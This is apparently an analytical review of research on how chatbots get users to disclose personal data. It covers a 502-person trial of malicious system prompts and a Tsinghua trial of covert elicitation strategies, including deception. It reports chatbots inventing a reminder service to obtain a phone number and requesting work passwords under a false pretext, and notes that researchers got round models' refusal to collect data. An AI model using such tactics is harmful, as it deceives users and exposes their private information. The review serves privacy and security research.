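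In a journal article the same year, Lucas and colleagues reported that people disclosed more honestly and openly when they thought they were speaking only to a computer, according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* In USC's account of the study, Lucas compares this to the difference between what people will admit in person and anonymously.

However, the comparison was between talking to a machine alone and talking to one while a stranger listened in. One participant complained that they would have talked more if nobody else had been there. A chatbot's operator may be listening in too, but little on the screen reminds users of this.

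Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) asked people to chat online, with no eavesdropper, about either something that worried them or their schedule for the day. Every partner was human, but the researchers told some participants that theirs was a chatbot. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that they used human partners because chatbots could not yet respond well to people's feelings. Participants who believed they were talking to a chatbot disclosed as much as those who believed they were talking to a person. Participants who talked about their worries felt better and more understood than those who described their schedules, and the benefit was the same whichever partner they believed they had.

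The study had 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. With about 49 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.6 standard deviations or more, so people may still disclose somewhat more or less to a supposed chatbot. An experiment with 286 people, reported in *Digital Confessions* (2024), could have detected a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. It also found no difference in how intimate people rated their disclosures to a chatbot and to a human.

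Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people disclose more to an asker that seems less human. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) describes work by Pickard and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to disclose shame to a bodiless voice than to an animated agent or a human interviewer. It also cites Wang and colleagues, whose participants were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an AI assistant. Both results fit the idea that people disclose more when the asker seems less like someone who might judge them. But PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people opened up more to a chatbot with a human name and introduction, even when they suspected it was a bot. The researchers said the effects were not dramatic.

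### Three weeks with a chatbot that confided

Lee and colleagues (2020) studied reciprocity over three weeks in *I Hear You, I Feel You*. They paid 47 university students in Japan US$160 each to talk to a chatbot on Facebook Messenger for about eight minutes a day. The chatbot asked about the student's mood and experiences every day. Every other day, it also asked two sensitive questions, on subjects such as abuse and sexual relationships, which students could decline to answer.

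The researchers divided the students into three groups of 15 or 16. The chatbot asked one group only the sensitive questions and briefly acknowledged their answers. It made small talk with the other two groups before asking these questions, saying little about itself to one group and expressing deeper thoughts and feelings to the other.

The researchers told all the students that the chatbot was based on a human counsellor's background and experience. They did this partly to give the chatbot a reason for asking sensitive questions, which makes the story a pretext in Hadnagy's broad sense. Because every group heard the same pretext, the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

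Two raters scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much information, thought and feeling they revealed. On the sensitive questions, students wrote the longest answers when the chatbot's small talk included deep self-disclosure and the shortest when there was no small talk. Both small-talk groups revealed more feeling than the group without small talk, and the gap widened after day 11. The information scores were 1.42 without small talk, 1.56 with shallow disclosure and 1.65 with deep disclosure, but these differences were not statistically significant.

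This result is important because information is the category closest to what an operator collecting personal data would want. The scores rose with the chatbot's disclosure, as reciprocity would predict, but the groups were too small to distinguish a modest effect from none. The group that heard no disclosures also had no small talk, so its lower scores may have had nothing to do with reciprocity. In a fairer comparison, between the two groups that had small talk, deeper disclosure by the chatbot significantly increased only the length of answers to sensitive questions.

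Follow-up interviews supported both explanations. One student in the deep-disclosure group felt a responsibility to answer seriously because the chatbot had shared details of its own. Students in the other groups said they felt no embarrassment because the chatbot was not human. One of them knew the research team could read the answers but felt safe because only the chatbot was there. This suggests that people may forget about an operator even when they know one exists.

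### What each explanation predicts for a friendly chatbot

If people apply social rules to machines by habit, a chatbot that shows warmth and confides in users should get more information from them than one that asks openly, even when they know it is software. Human-like details should help. In principle, the habit could extend to any information, including a phone number.

If people disclose more to a computer because they expect no judgment, a chatbot that asks openly already has this advantage. Warmth would then add little, and it might even reduce disclosure by making the chatbot seem more like a person with opinions. A promise not to judge could still help users who were unsure. The advantage should be greatest for embarrassing subjects. People seldom withhold a phone number because they fear disapproval. They are more likely to worry about who will call, and talking to a machine doesn't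 remove that worry.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the chatbot's warmth and what users believe about who is listening. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes the 502-person trial, in which the reciprocal chatbot combined empathy and shared stories with a non-judgmental manner. A high rate of disclosure to that chatbot would therefore fit either explanation.

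### Failed replications and fading novelty

Some of the evidence for CASA has not held up. In the original 1994 experiment on politeness, students took a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. Those who rated the lesson on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 9, while those who used a different computer in another room gave it 4.5. People are similarly kinder about someone's work to their face. Each group had only ten students.

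Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Her result rules out an effect near the original size of about 1.5 standard deviations, but not one of up to about 0.3, which would still be useful to an operator. She also notes that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. The experiment tested only politeness, and she calls for direct replications of the other CASA studies.

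Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a machine socially while it is new to them and stop as they get used to it. She cites later studies that found social responses to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 and to the virtual assistant Alexa, but not to robots in 2021. But one of her examples, a 2003 study of a text chatbot, doesn't fit, because it found no social response even though few people can have been used to chatbots by then.

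She also cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it less likeable, believable and intimate with each conversation. But students in Lee and colleagues' deep-disclosure group felt closer to their chatbot by the end, with average intimacy rising from 4.9 to 5.9 out of 7. Their chatbot gave consistent details about its supposed background, which may have kept them interested. Students in that study still wrote less about their daily lives as the weeks passed. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) describes the wider findings on disclosure by machines as mixed, and cites research in which even deep disclosure by a chatbot failed to create intimacy.

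Researchers disagree about what this means for language models. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that CASA will apply because such models are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revised version of the theory, in which people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines. Those habits do not necessarily make people more careful. Someone who has learned that a chatbot gives better advice when she describes her situation may volunteer details without encouragement.

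### What scripted replies leave untested

Most of these systems could make little use of what people told them. Lee and colleagues' chatbot mainly followed fixed rules and answered with stock phrases before moving on. One student who had expected advice felt that it did not care what she had shared. Another, who had no small talk with it, found it slightly impolite. SimSensei could choose follow-up questions and sympathetic remarks, but only from a prepared library, which its hidden operators also used.

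A language model can respond to the details of what a user says, tell a story that matches her problem and connect its next request to her last answer. This might strengthen reciprocity, because the exchange would feel less one-sided. It might also weaken the advantage of talking to a machine, because close attention to an embarrassing answer could make the user feel judged. Experiments with scripted systems can't show which effect is larger.

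The human partners in Ho and colleagues' experiment could adapt their replies, so of these studies it most resembles a conversation with a language model. But the partners were not trying to collect personal details. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Gratch and colleagues tested whether friendliness gets people to hand over true names, addresses or account numbers. Their questions were about moods, symptoms and painful experiences, which people may find relief in discussing. Giving out an address offers no such relief, so a chatbot that gets people to discuss these subjects may still fail to get their personal details.

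## A randomised trial with 502 people: four kinds of system prompt

Unlike the researchers who used scripted systems, Zhan and colleagues used language models and counted the personal details people gave away. Their trial, which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, is the most direct test so far of whether a system prompt that builds rapport collects more personal data from users than one that simply asks for it.

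### Four prompts and three models

The researchers compared four kinds of system prompt. The direct chatbot asked openly for personal information in every exchange and had no strategy for encouraging answers. The user-benefit chatbot first dealt with the user's request, for instance by recommending books, and then asked for personal information. The reciprocal chatbot did the same but also tried to build rapport. It offered empathy and emotional support, validated the user's feelings, told short stories about other people's similar experiences, refrained from judging and promised confidentiality. The benign chatbot ran on the model's default prompt, with no instructions to collect personal information.

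The fairest test of rapport compares the user-benefit and reciprocal chatbots, because both were supposed to help before they asked. But the reciprocal chatbot combined several techniques, and the trial can't show which of them mattered. For example, its promise of confidentiality might have reassured people even if the chatbot had been brusque. None of the strategies included an invented reason for asking or a planned progression from small requests to large ones, so the trial provides better evidence about rapport than about pretexting or foot-in-the-door.

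The models declined a plain instruction to collect personal data, and the researchers found a way around this.

Each prompt ran on three openly available models, which made twelve chatbots. Two were small models, Mistral 7B and a version of Meta's Llama 3, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). The third was a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion. The researchers chose models they could run on the university's own computers so that no conversations went to an outside company. To see whether commercial models would behave similarly, they gave the candidate models and GPT-4o the same invented user messages and compared the replies for meaning, context and emotional tone. The replies from Llama and Mistral closely resembled GPT-4o's. Google's Gemma often strayed from its instructions, so the researchers dropped it.

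### Participants who did not know what the study was about

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They had to have used chatbots before and completed at least 500 earlier tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%. Of the 600 who finished, the researchers removed 60 who failed an attention check, 30 who hardly interacted with the chatbot and eight who gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire. That left 502 people, with 40 to 45 in each of the twelve groups and about 125 for each kind of prompt. A third lived in the UK, and most of the others lived elsewhere in Europe or in the US. Nearly all had used ChatGPT.

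The researchers told participants only that they wanted to learn about people's experience of talking to a chatbot. Anyone who knew the real subject would have been on guard. Participants could discuss whatever they liked, and the researchers suggested some openings. They then answered questions about privacy, trust and how truthful they had been. At the end, the researchers explained the study's purpose and let people withdraw themselves and their data. The study took about 20 minutes and paid $4.

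The researchers chose a sample size that would detect medium-sized effects because they were not interested in small ones. Their target corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.5, slightly above the 0.2 to 0.4 expected from experiments between people.

### Counting disclosures

The researchers counted disclosures using NuExtract, a language model specialised in extracting structured information from text. They used it to search the conversations for 103 categories of personal data, from names and hobbies to national identity and credit card numbers. They compiled these categories from US government guidance, American and European privacy law, and earlier research on which information people consider sensitive.

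To check the software, one of the researchers coded 60 conversations by hand, five from each group, with 1,612 turns in total. Agreement between the researcher and the software, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.818, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An older tool, Microsoft's Presidio, reached only 0.32. The software and one careful reader therefore found much the same things, though both could still have missed some. But the researchers wanted the counts mainly to compare chatbots, and errors that affected all the chatbots equally would not change their ranking.

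More seriously, the measure gives a hobby the same weight as a card number and counts a false birthday the same as a real one.

### The direct chatbot got more data than the friendly one

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most personal data, in similar amounts. The reciprocal chatbot collected less than either but more than the benign chatbot, which got almost nothing from most users. Every difference except the one between the direct and user-benefit chatbots was highly significant (p < 0.001). The test statistic implies that the kind of prompt accounts for a large share, about 44%, of the variation in how conversations ranked by the amount of data collected. Much of that presumably comes from the gap between the chatbots that asked for data and the one that rarely did.

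Zhan and colleagues had predicted that the user-benefit chatbot would collect the most personal data, because people often trade privacy for something useful. It may have collected no more than the direct chatbot because the two behaved more alike than planned. Without being told to, the direct chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking for data in 54.1% of its conversations.

The result for the reciprocal chatbot is more surprising, because anyone who had read the social engineers' manuals would expect the opposite. Two details in the paper suggest that warmth did not make people less forthcoming. Zhan and colleagues found no significant difference in how regularly the three data-seeking chatbots asked for personal information during a conversation. On the largest model, users answered 88% of the reciprocal chatbot's questions and 84% of the user-benefit chatbot's, so they were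 about equally willing to reply.

The reciprocal chatbot may have collected less because it asked for less at a time. A reply with three sentences of sympathy has less room for questions than one that immediately asks for age, job and home town. A more persistent version might have collected as much. This is only a plausible reading, because the figures of 84% and 88% come from about 40 people each.

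Most of the information people disclosed was not very sensitive. Age, hobbies and country came up most often with every kind of prompt, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Some participants mentioned health conditions or income, but less often. Zhan and colleagues suggest that users may have been more careful with sensitive details or that the chatbots may have asked for them less.

### How many of the answers were true

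The chatbots rank differently on truthfulness. Users of the direct and user-benefit chatbots were significantly more likely to say afterwards that they had given false or incomplete information. Users of the reciprocal chatbot were as unlikely to report giving false data as users of the benign one.

Zhan and colleagues could check some of these statements because Prolific already held participants' age, gender, country of residence, ethnicity, and employment and student status. They took a random sample of 70 people who said they had given false data and 70 who said they had not. Only 61 of the 140 had disclosed something they could check. The researchers also counted obvious inventions as false, such as a request to be called "Mr. T". Of the 41 who admitted lying, 40 had given false details, and of the 20 who said they had been truthful, 17 had given details that matched. Overall, 93% of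 the 61 had been honest about whether they had lied.

Of the 40 verified false cases, 16 came from the direct chatbot (40%), 17 from the user-benefit chatbot (42.5%), four from the reciprocal chatbot (10%) and three from the benign one (7.5%). These percentages are shares of the 40 cases, not rates of lying within each group. The benign chatbot's count means little because it hardly ever asked for anything, so its users had few occasions to lie. Comparing the reciprocal and direct chatbots is fairer because they asked about equally often. If both had been equally likely to produce a verified lie, a split at least as uneven as four to 16 would happen only about 1% of the time.

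This is better evidence than the password experiment in Luxembourg, where the interviewers had to take people's word. But three of the 20 people who said they had been truthful had given details that did not match their records, so some of the answers that people described as real are probably still false. Prolific's records also could not confirm anyone's hobbies, health or family circumstances.

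Zhan and colleagues conclude that the reciprocal chatbot elicited less data but more truthful data. They do not report how many true items each chatbot collected, so it is unclear which collected more. Suppose the direct chatbot collected 20 items per conversation and the reciprocal chatbot collected 12, a tenth of them false. The direct chatbot would still collect more true items unless at least 46% of its own were false. An operator might prefer the smaller set even so, because someone who wants to impersonate a user needs to know which details, such as a birthday, are real.

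### Perceived risk and trust

The questionnaire also asked people to rate the chatbot on five-point scales. They thought the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and rated their questions as less relevant and less justified than those of the other two chatbots. They also saw these two as riskier for their privacy. They rated the reciprocal chatbot as the least risky of the three that sought data. Its ratings for trust, and for how relevant and justified its questions were, did not differ significantly from those of the benign chatbot, which had rarely asked for data.

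| Measure | Direct | User-benefit | Reciprocal | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of personal data | Highest, level with user-benefit | Highest, level with direct | In between | Close to none |
| Verified false cases, out of 40 | 16 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Perceived privacy risk | High | High | Lowest of the three that sought data | Low |
| Trust | Lower than reciprocal and benign | Lower than benign | Similar to benign | Similar to reciprocal |

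The direct or user-benefit prompt would work best for an operator who wanted as many details as possible, true or not, while the reciprocal prompt would suit one who wanted reliable answers from users who did not feel that anything was wrong. The ratings also support the practitioners' idea that a good approach leaves the target comfortable, although the data on how much users disclosed do not.

It is unclear why the reciprocal chatbot's users felt comfortable. If it did ask for fewer details at a time, that alone may have made it seem less intrusive, and perhaps also led people to lie less. To separate this effect from that of friendliness, a study would need to compare a warm chatbot with a plain one that asks for the same items at the same pace.

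José Such, one of the researchers, says in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025) that under some strategies users notice the chatbot asking strange questions, while under the social ones they don't notice and follow the conversation naturally. This goes slightly beyond what the questionnaire can show, because it covered risk, trust and the relevance of the questions, but not whether people suspected a hidden purpose. People who perceived little risk may not have noticed one, or they may have noticed and not minded sharing details such as their age and hobbies.

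A later experiment gives another reason to be careful with ratings of this kind, because how safe people feel may be a poor guide to how much they have exposed. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some could edit their answers afterwards, with or without software that highlighted identifying details. Those with the software removed more of these details, but all the groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy.

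### What participants liked and disliked

Users of the reciprocal chatbot often described it as supportive. The researchers quote several of them in the slides for their 2025 talk, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI (CAI) Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. One participant felt "comfortable enough to share more". Another compared the conversation to chatting with a friend on a messaging app and planned to act on the chatbot's advice. A third noticed the requests for personal information but did not mind them because they were polite and not too sensitive.

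People complained that the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked questions that were irrelevant, abrupt, too direct or too sensitive. The researchers also checked the conversations for users who refused to answer, objected to a question or tried to change the subject.

A minority of the reciprocal chatbot's users had a different complaint, that its relatable stories felt artificial. None complained about its supportive manner. Zhan and colleagues infer that a chatbot could do better by dropping the stories for people who dislike them. The stories were the closest the chatbot came to disclosing something personal in return. They described other people's experiences, so the chatbot did not have to invent a life of its own, but some users still found them unconvincing.

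A robot experiment also casts doubt on whether such confidences get people to disclose more. In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had an industrial robot arm make small talk, written by GPT-4o, with 50 people while they sorted pipe fittings. The arm said little about itself to half of the participants and mentioned fictional past experiences to the rest. People disclosed more to the arm when it said little about itself, and felt they worked better with it. The sample was small, and few people expect a robot arm to have a past, so this does not refute the Japanese study in which students wrote longer answers to a chatbot that shared deep feelings.

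A chatbot's attentiveness may matter more than the confidences it shares. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people in the US who had felt that a chatbot was empathic. Most did not believe that it shared their feelings or cared about them. Even so, they said that its detailed understanding of their situation, and the help it gave, led them to disclose sensitive things they would otherwise have kept private. These are people's own explanations of their behaviour, from a group chosen because they had perceived empathy. But they fit the comments in the trial, where one user praised the reciprocal chatbot for asking relevant questions that helped to expand the conversation.

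### Larger models collected more

Chatbots that ran on the largest model collected significantly more personal data than those on either of the two small models, which did not differ significantly from each other. Participants' perceptions hardly varied between models, and they did not see the largest one as a greater privacy risk.

The researchers attribute the largest model's advantage to more natural conversation, more complex reasoning and better advice. When one participant said that they liked to dance with squirrels, it remarked on how unusual their home was, gave some facts about squirrel species and followed up on the home by asking whether they lived with family or roommates. The smaller Llama model told a participant from the coast that it was glad they enjoyed beaches, then asked an unrelated question about what they did for a living.

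Mistral tended to stop asking for data after the first few turns. The averages for each kind of prompt therefore combine chatbots that followed their instructions with others that followed them only partly, so the overall ranking is a little less informative about what a capable model would do with the same prompt.

### A web form as a comparison

An appendix to the paper compares the chatbots with an ordinary form. The researchers recruited 50 new people, promised them a conversation with a chatbot, and invited them to provide personal details first for a more personalised experience. The form had 14 fields, including age, income, religion and place of birth, and an open question about anything else that might help. Filling it in was optional, and the conversation never took place.

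Only 12 people (24%) gave any information on the form. Four of the 12 gave false details, including all three who completed every field. By comparison, 39 of 40 people (97.5%) disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot on the largest model, as did 40 of 43 (93%) to the reciprocal chatbot on that model.

Participants also told the chatbots things that a form would be unlikely to cover. The open question received three short answers, including "I like country music". A participant who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice told it how the couple had met at 16, that the wedding would be in August and that their mother had always opposed the relationship. The last detail is partly the mother's private business, and Zhan and colleagues point out that users can expose friends and relatives this way without their consent.

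The gap between 24% and over 90% still exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, while chatbot users who wanted to decline had to ignore the question or type a refusal. The form also asked for everything before people had received any help. And a participant counted as disclosing to a chatbot if the whole conversation contained a single item from any of 103 categories, which is hard to avoid when asking for advice about one's own life. The paper also contrasts the 6% of people who completed every field of the form with the more than 80% of questions that chatbot users answered, but these figures measure different things. Someone who filled in all but one field would be excluded from the 6% despite having answered almost every question.

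Zhan and colleagues say in the appendix that they chose these two groups because these had been the most successful at getting people to disclose. If success means the volume of data disclosed, then the reciprocal prompt did better than the direct prompt on the largest and most capable of the three models, which would be the reverse of their overall ranking.

### "Most effective" and "12.5 times"

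Asking directly produced more data than the social strategies did, but much of the publicity gave the impression that the friendly chatbot had collected the most. Desmarais (2025), in the Euronews article *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, wrongly reported that chatbots using empathy or emotional support "extracted the most information". *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a summary from HASP Lab, the researchers' own laboratory, mentions that the social strategies worked especially well but leaves out that direct asking produced more. The researchers prepared that summary with ChatGPT's help.

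The confusion starts with the paper's own wording. Zhan and colleagues' abstract calls strategies based on the social nature of privacy "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks", and their introduction describes the reciprocal technique as the most effective at collecting more data while keeping perceived risk lowest. Both descriptions are defensible if "effective" means a balance of volume, truthfulness and low suspicion, but a reader who stops at the abstract will naturally take it to mean volume.

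The most often repeated claim is that people may disclose "up to 12.5 times more" about themselves to a malicious chatbot. It appears in the study's press release, King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), which does not explain the calculation. The figure is not in the text of the paper or the conference slides, and it cannot be traced to any result reported there.

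The "up to" figure most likely compares one of the data-seeking groups with the benign chatbot, since "up to" suggests the largest of several ratios. The benign chatbot collected close to nothing, so a small change in its count would change the ratio a lot. If it drew two items in a typical conversation, a chatbot that drew 25 would have collected 12.5 times as many, but if it drew four, the ratio would be about six. Wherever the figure comes from, a comparison with a chatbot that seldom asks for data can't show the effect of rapport. Outsiders can't recount the disclosures because the researchers withheld the conversations, having found that a participant's career history could be enough to identify them even without names or addresses.

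### How far the results apply

The participants had more reason to cooperate than ordinary users do. They entered their Prolific ID before the conversation, they had been selected for nearly always satisfying researchers, and, unlike ordinary users, they would have lost a $4 payment by closing the window. The trial therefore can't show how many people would abandon a chatbot that kept asking questions. This limitation matters most for the direct and user-benefit chatbots, which annoyed people the most.

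Participants may also have trusted the chatbots because a university ran them. Zhan and colleagues reply that people did not know the study's purpose, that their trust and honesty varied with the chatbot, and that many lied about details that Prolific already held. These points make it unlikely that trust in the university produced the differences between chatbots. That trust may still have raised disclosure to all of them, so the ranking is more likely to hold for an unknown operator than the figures above 90%. Participants said they would be about as willing to share the same information with a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT, but people's predictions of their own behaviour have often been wrong in this field.

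Most of the data in the trial was not very sensitive, so the trial doesn't show whether rapport helps to obtain details a thief could use straight away. Many of the Dutch shoppers gave a stranger half of their bank account number with almost no rapport, and it is unclear from the trial how a friendly chatbot would compare. Rapport might matter more for such details, because people have more reason to hesitate, or it might stop working once they think about the risk.

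Each participant also had only one conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five daily conversations with chatbots that gave relationship advice. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it remembered them or had information about them. None of these chatbots was trying to collect data for an operator, but if familiarity changes how people feel about an ordinary assistant, twenty minutes may be too short to show the effects of rapport or how soon people tire of it.

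All three models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which can keep to a plan for much longer than Mistral could and make better use of what a user has told them. The largest model's advantage suggests that newer models would collect more data without seeming riskier. But newer models may be more reluctant to follow such a prompt, and users have had two more years to get used to chatbots. The comparison with GPT-4o showed only that it wrote similar replies to invented messages, and no participant talked to it.

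No direct replication of the trial seems to have appeared. The closest follow-up is *Power of Words* (2025), which concerns chatbots meant to elicit targeted information without users noticing that purpose. It starts from the observation that users often see chatbots that seek their data as high-risk and may give them made-up answers.

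## A trial of targeted elicitation with 84 people

The 502-person trial counted every personal detail that users revealed, but someone who wants to misuse data often needs a specific kind, such as a phone number or an account name. In November 2024 Shuning Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing tested whether a chatbot could obtain a specific kind. Their paper, *Power of Words*, describes a trial in which 84 people asked chatbots for help with everyday tasks. The chatbots helped, but they also had instructions to seek personal information without the user noticing. They sought one chosen kind of information from about half of the participants and any personal information from the rest.

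The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines elicitation between people as collecting information that isn't readily available, without raising suspicion that anyone wants specific facts. By that definition, a chatbot has to get the right information without making the user wonder why it asked.

### Four strategies and a baseline with the same aim

The researchers wrote instructions for four conversational strategies. In gradual transition, the chatbot started with an ordinary topic and moved towards a sensitive one. In another strategy, it made a false statement about the user, who might then correct it. Social influence meant mentioning what other people do, or appealing to reciprocity or to a commitment the user had made. Deception meant misleading the user about the situation, for example by offering a service that supposedly needed the information.

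Human interviewers already use false statements in this way. An FBI (2015) list of elicitation techniques includes saying something wrong in the hope that the listener will correct it. Deception is the closest of the four strategies to a pretext because it can supply an invented reason for asking. However, it is not a pure test of pretexting, because its instructions also included false claims that users might correct, which overlapped with the false-statement strategy.

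The researchers took their own names for the strategies from *23 Ways to Nudge* (Caraban, Karapanos and colleagues, 2019), a review of 71 papers on software that steers people's behaviour without removing any of their options. The names can be misleading. For example, the Tsinghua team called the false-statement strategy "confront", but the review uses that word for designs that make people stop and think, such as a ten-second delay before a Facebook post goes out. Several of the review's examples were meant to protect privacy.

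An adaptive version of the chatbot chose among the four strategies as the conversation went on. It used a language model to judge how willing the user seemed to share information and how specific their answers were. The researchers tested such judgements on 200 conversations from public collections and found that they closely matched a human annotator's. Another version picked a strategy at random for each reply, which helps to show whether adapting to the user has any effect beyond that of varying the strategy.

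The baseline chatbot used none of the strategies, but it had the same hidden aim as the others. Software also revised its replies in the same way to make them seem less intrusive.

The researchers recruited participants with posters in WeChat groups. Most were university students, their average age was 24, and 50 of the 84 had a technical background. Each had nine conversations in Chinese about study, work and daily life, on a website that looked like ChatGPT. They asked their own questions and stopped when they were satisfied. Each participant spent about 50 minutes on the conversations and received 90 yuan. The researchers told participants beforehand that the study was about people's general experience of chatbots, and warned them that talking to one may expose private information. They explained the real purpose at the end.

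### How often each strategy worked

All six versions that used strategies got the chosen kind of information more often than the baseline did.

| Version | What the chatbot did | Success rate | Approximate *d* compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Chose a strategy to suit the user | 73.3% | 0.95 |
| Deception | Misled the user about the situation | 63.3% | 0.70 |
| Random | Switched strategies by chance | 56.8% | 0.55 |
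| Social influence | Mentioned other people or appealed to reciprocity | 53.5% | 0.48 |
| Gradual transition | Moved from ordinary topics to sensitive ones | 49.5% | 0.39 |
| False statements | Invited the user to correct a mistake | 46.2% | 0.31 |
| Baseline | Had the same aim but no strategy | 32.7% | – |

The last column uses the same conversion as the earlier comparison of experiments between people, in which most techniques had an effect of 0.2 to 0.4. Gradual transition and false statements fall within that range. Deception and the adaptive version are well above it, which would make them more effective than most techniques human askers have used in experiments. The groups were too small for these figures to be reliable.

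The adaptive version did 16.5 percentage points better than random switching and 10 points better than deception alone. Adapting to the user may have helped, so some of the adaptive version's lead over the baseline may be due to it, but much of that lead could have come from using the strategies at all.

The paper's abstract reports a larger effect, a 205.4% increase in targeted information. This figure compares the share of conversations that produced at least one targeted item, which was 61.7% with strategies and 20.2% for the baseline. The six success rates in the table average 57.1%, about 75% above the baseline's 32.7%. The paper also defines success as obtaining at least one targeted item, so that definition would fit both sets of figures. Because it does not explain why they differ, the smaller increase is safer to quote.

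### Which information the chatbots got

The social influence version collected the most personal data overall, an average of 3.71 items per conversation, but only 0.31 of these were of the targeted kind. The adaptive version collected 3.24 items, of which 1.02 were targeted. When a chatbot remarks on other people's habits, users are encouraged to talk about their own and may go on to mention many other things. This would suit an operator who collects any personal data it can, but it works poorly for getting a specific item such as a phone number.

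But these averages don't fit the success rates. If 53.5% of social-influence conversations had produced at least one item of the right kind, the average could not be as low as 0.31. Either one of the figures is wrong or they measure different things, so it is unclear how badly social influence did.

The results also depended on the kind of personal data the chatbot was trying to collect. The researchers used six categories from *The Effects of Different Personal Data Categories on Information Privacy Concern*, a survey of 465 Malaysians by Chua, Ooi and Herbland (2021). The examples below come from that survey, and the percentages are the shares of conversations in which users revealed each kind of information.

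| Kind of information | Examples | When the chatbot sought it | When the chatbot sought anything personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | Interests, habits, family | 98.4% | 89% |
| Tracking | Phone number, address, location | 66% | 19% |
| Financial | Bank account, loans, purchases | 60% | 18% |
| Medical | Diagnoses, prescriptions | 55% | 20% |
| Social and economic | Age, ethnicity, job | 53% | 42% |
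| Authenticating | Passwords, identity numbers, usernames | 43.7% | 0% |

The 98.4% for lifestyle facts is weak evidence of the chatbots' skill, because people mention such facts anyway when they ask for advice. Users revealed them in at least three quarters of conversations even when the chatbot was targeting something else. Tracking, financial and medical details provide much better evidence that a chatbot can steer a conversation towards a particular kind of information. Users revealed each of these in about a fifth of conversations when the chatbot had no particular target, and in more than half when the chatbot targeted that kind of detail.

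The most alarming figure is for authenticating data, which in the survey's scheme includes social media usernames as well as passwords. Many people make their usernames public, and the paper gives no separate figure for passwords, so it doesn't show how many people gave up their passwords.

In the Malaysian survey, people worried most about authentication and financial data and least about lifestyle and social or economic facts. Yet the chatbots got financial details slightly more often than social and economic ones. The task may have mattered as much as the sensitivity of the information. Conversations about study produced an average of 0.89 items of the kind sought, compared with 0.76 for work and 0.54 for daily life. The researchers suggest that some tasks give a chatbot a more natural way to ask for the information. For example, a question about money fits easily into a conversation about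 paying for a course.

### A phone number given and a password refused

The paper recounts two of the conversations, with details changed to protect the participants. In one, a student asked for help managing time before final exams. The chatbot recommended a well-known technique for dividing work into short sessions and asked what the student found distracting. The student named an online game. The chatbot then offered to set up personal reminders and said it needed a phone number to do so. The student liked the idea and gave the number, and the chatbot replied that the reminders were ready, although it had made the service up.

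This is pretexting in the full sense, and the pretext was a good one because reminders would have helped with the problem the student had just described, and they do require a way to reach the student. The chatbot had no information about the student beforehand, but after two messages it had enough to make up a suitable reason.

In the other conversation, a user wanted to organise project files for a team at work. The chatbot asked which software the team used, and the user named the company's internal system. The chatbot said other professionals found this system hard to connect to outside tools, and the user agreed that it was annoying. The chatbot then claimed it could connect to the system and synchronise the files if the user provided the login details. The user refused because company policy forbade sharing work passwords. The chatbot accepted this at once and went back to helping with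 the files.

The pretext was about as plausible as the one that got the phone number. Nothing in the conversation suggests that the user saw through it, and someone who believed it could have given the same answer. A fixed rule can therefore protect people who haven't noticed the deception. It also lets them refuse without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

People may also remember a rule longer than a warning. CREST's *the a to z of information elicitation* cites a Dutch finding, under "decay", that information campaigns against telephone scams soon stop helping. That evidence is thin, but it makes sense that people forget a leaflet sooner than a rule they apply every time someone asks for a password.

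But the researchers chose this single conversation as an example, so it can't show how often such rules hold. Many of the people who gave interviewers in Luxembourg a password had presumably heard that they shouldn't. Rules also protect only the information they cover, and few people have one about phone numbers, which shops and clinics routinely ask for. Before refusing, the user had told the chatbot the name of the company's system and confirmed that outside tools could not connect to it. A human social engineer could use those details to sound like a colleague in a later call.

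### Six people in each group

The trial tested seven versions of the chatbot in two settings, which makes 14 groups of about six people. Each person had nine conversations, so each success rate in the first table is based on roughly 54 conversations. If these were independent, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The true margin is larger, because someone who is open in one conversation will probably be open in the next. Participants also varied widely in how much they disclosed, and the one who disclosed least gave away only 12.9% as much as the one who disclosed most.

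The order of the four strategies could therefore easily change in another trial. Another reason not to rely on it is that Caraban and colleagues found no clear link between the kind of nudge and whether it worked. Success depended on how the designers had applied the nudge in a particular setting.

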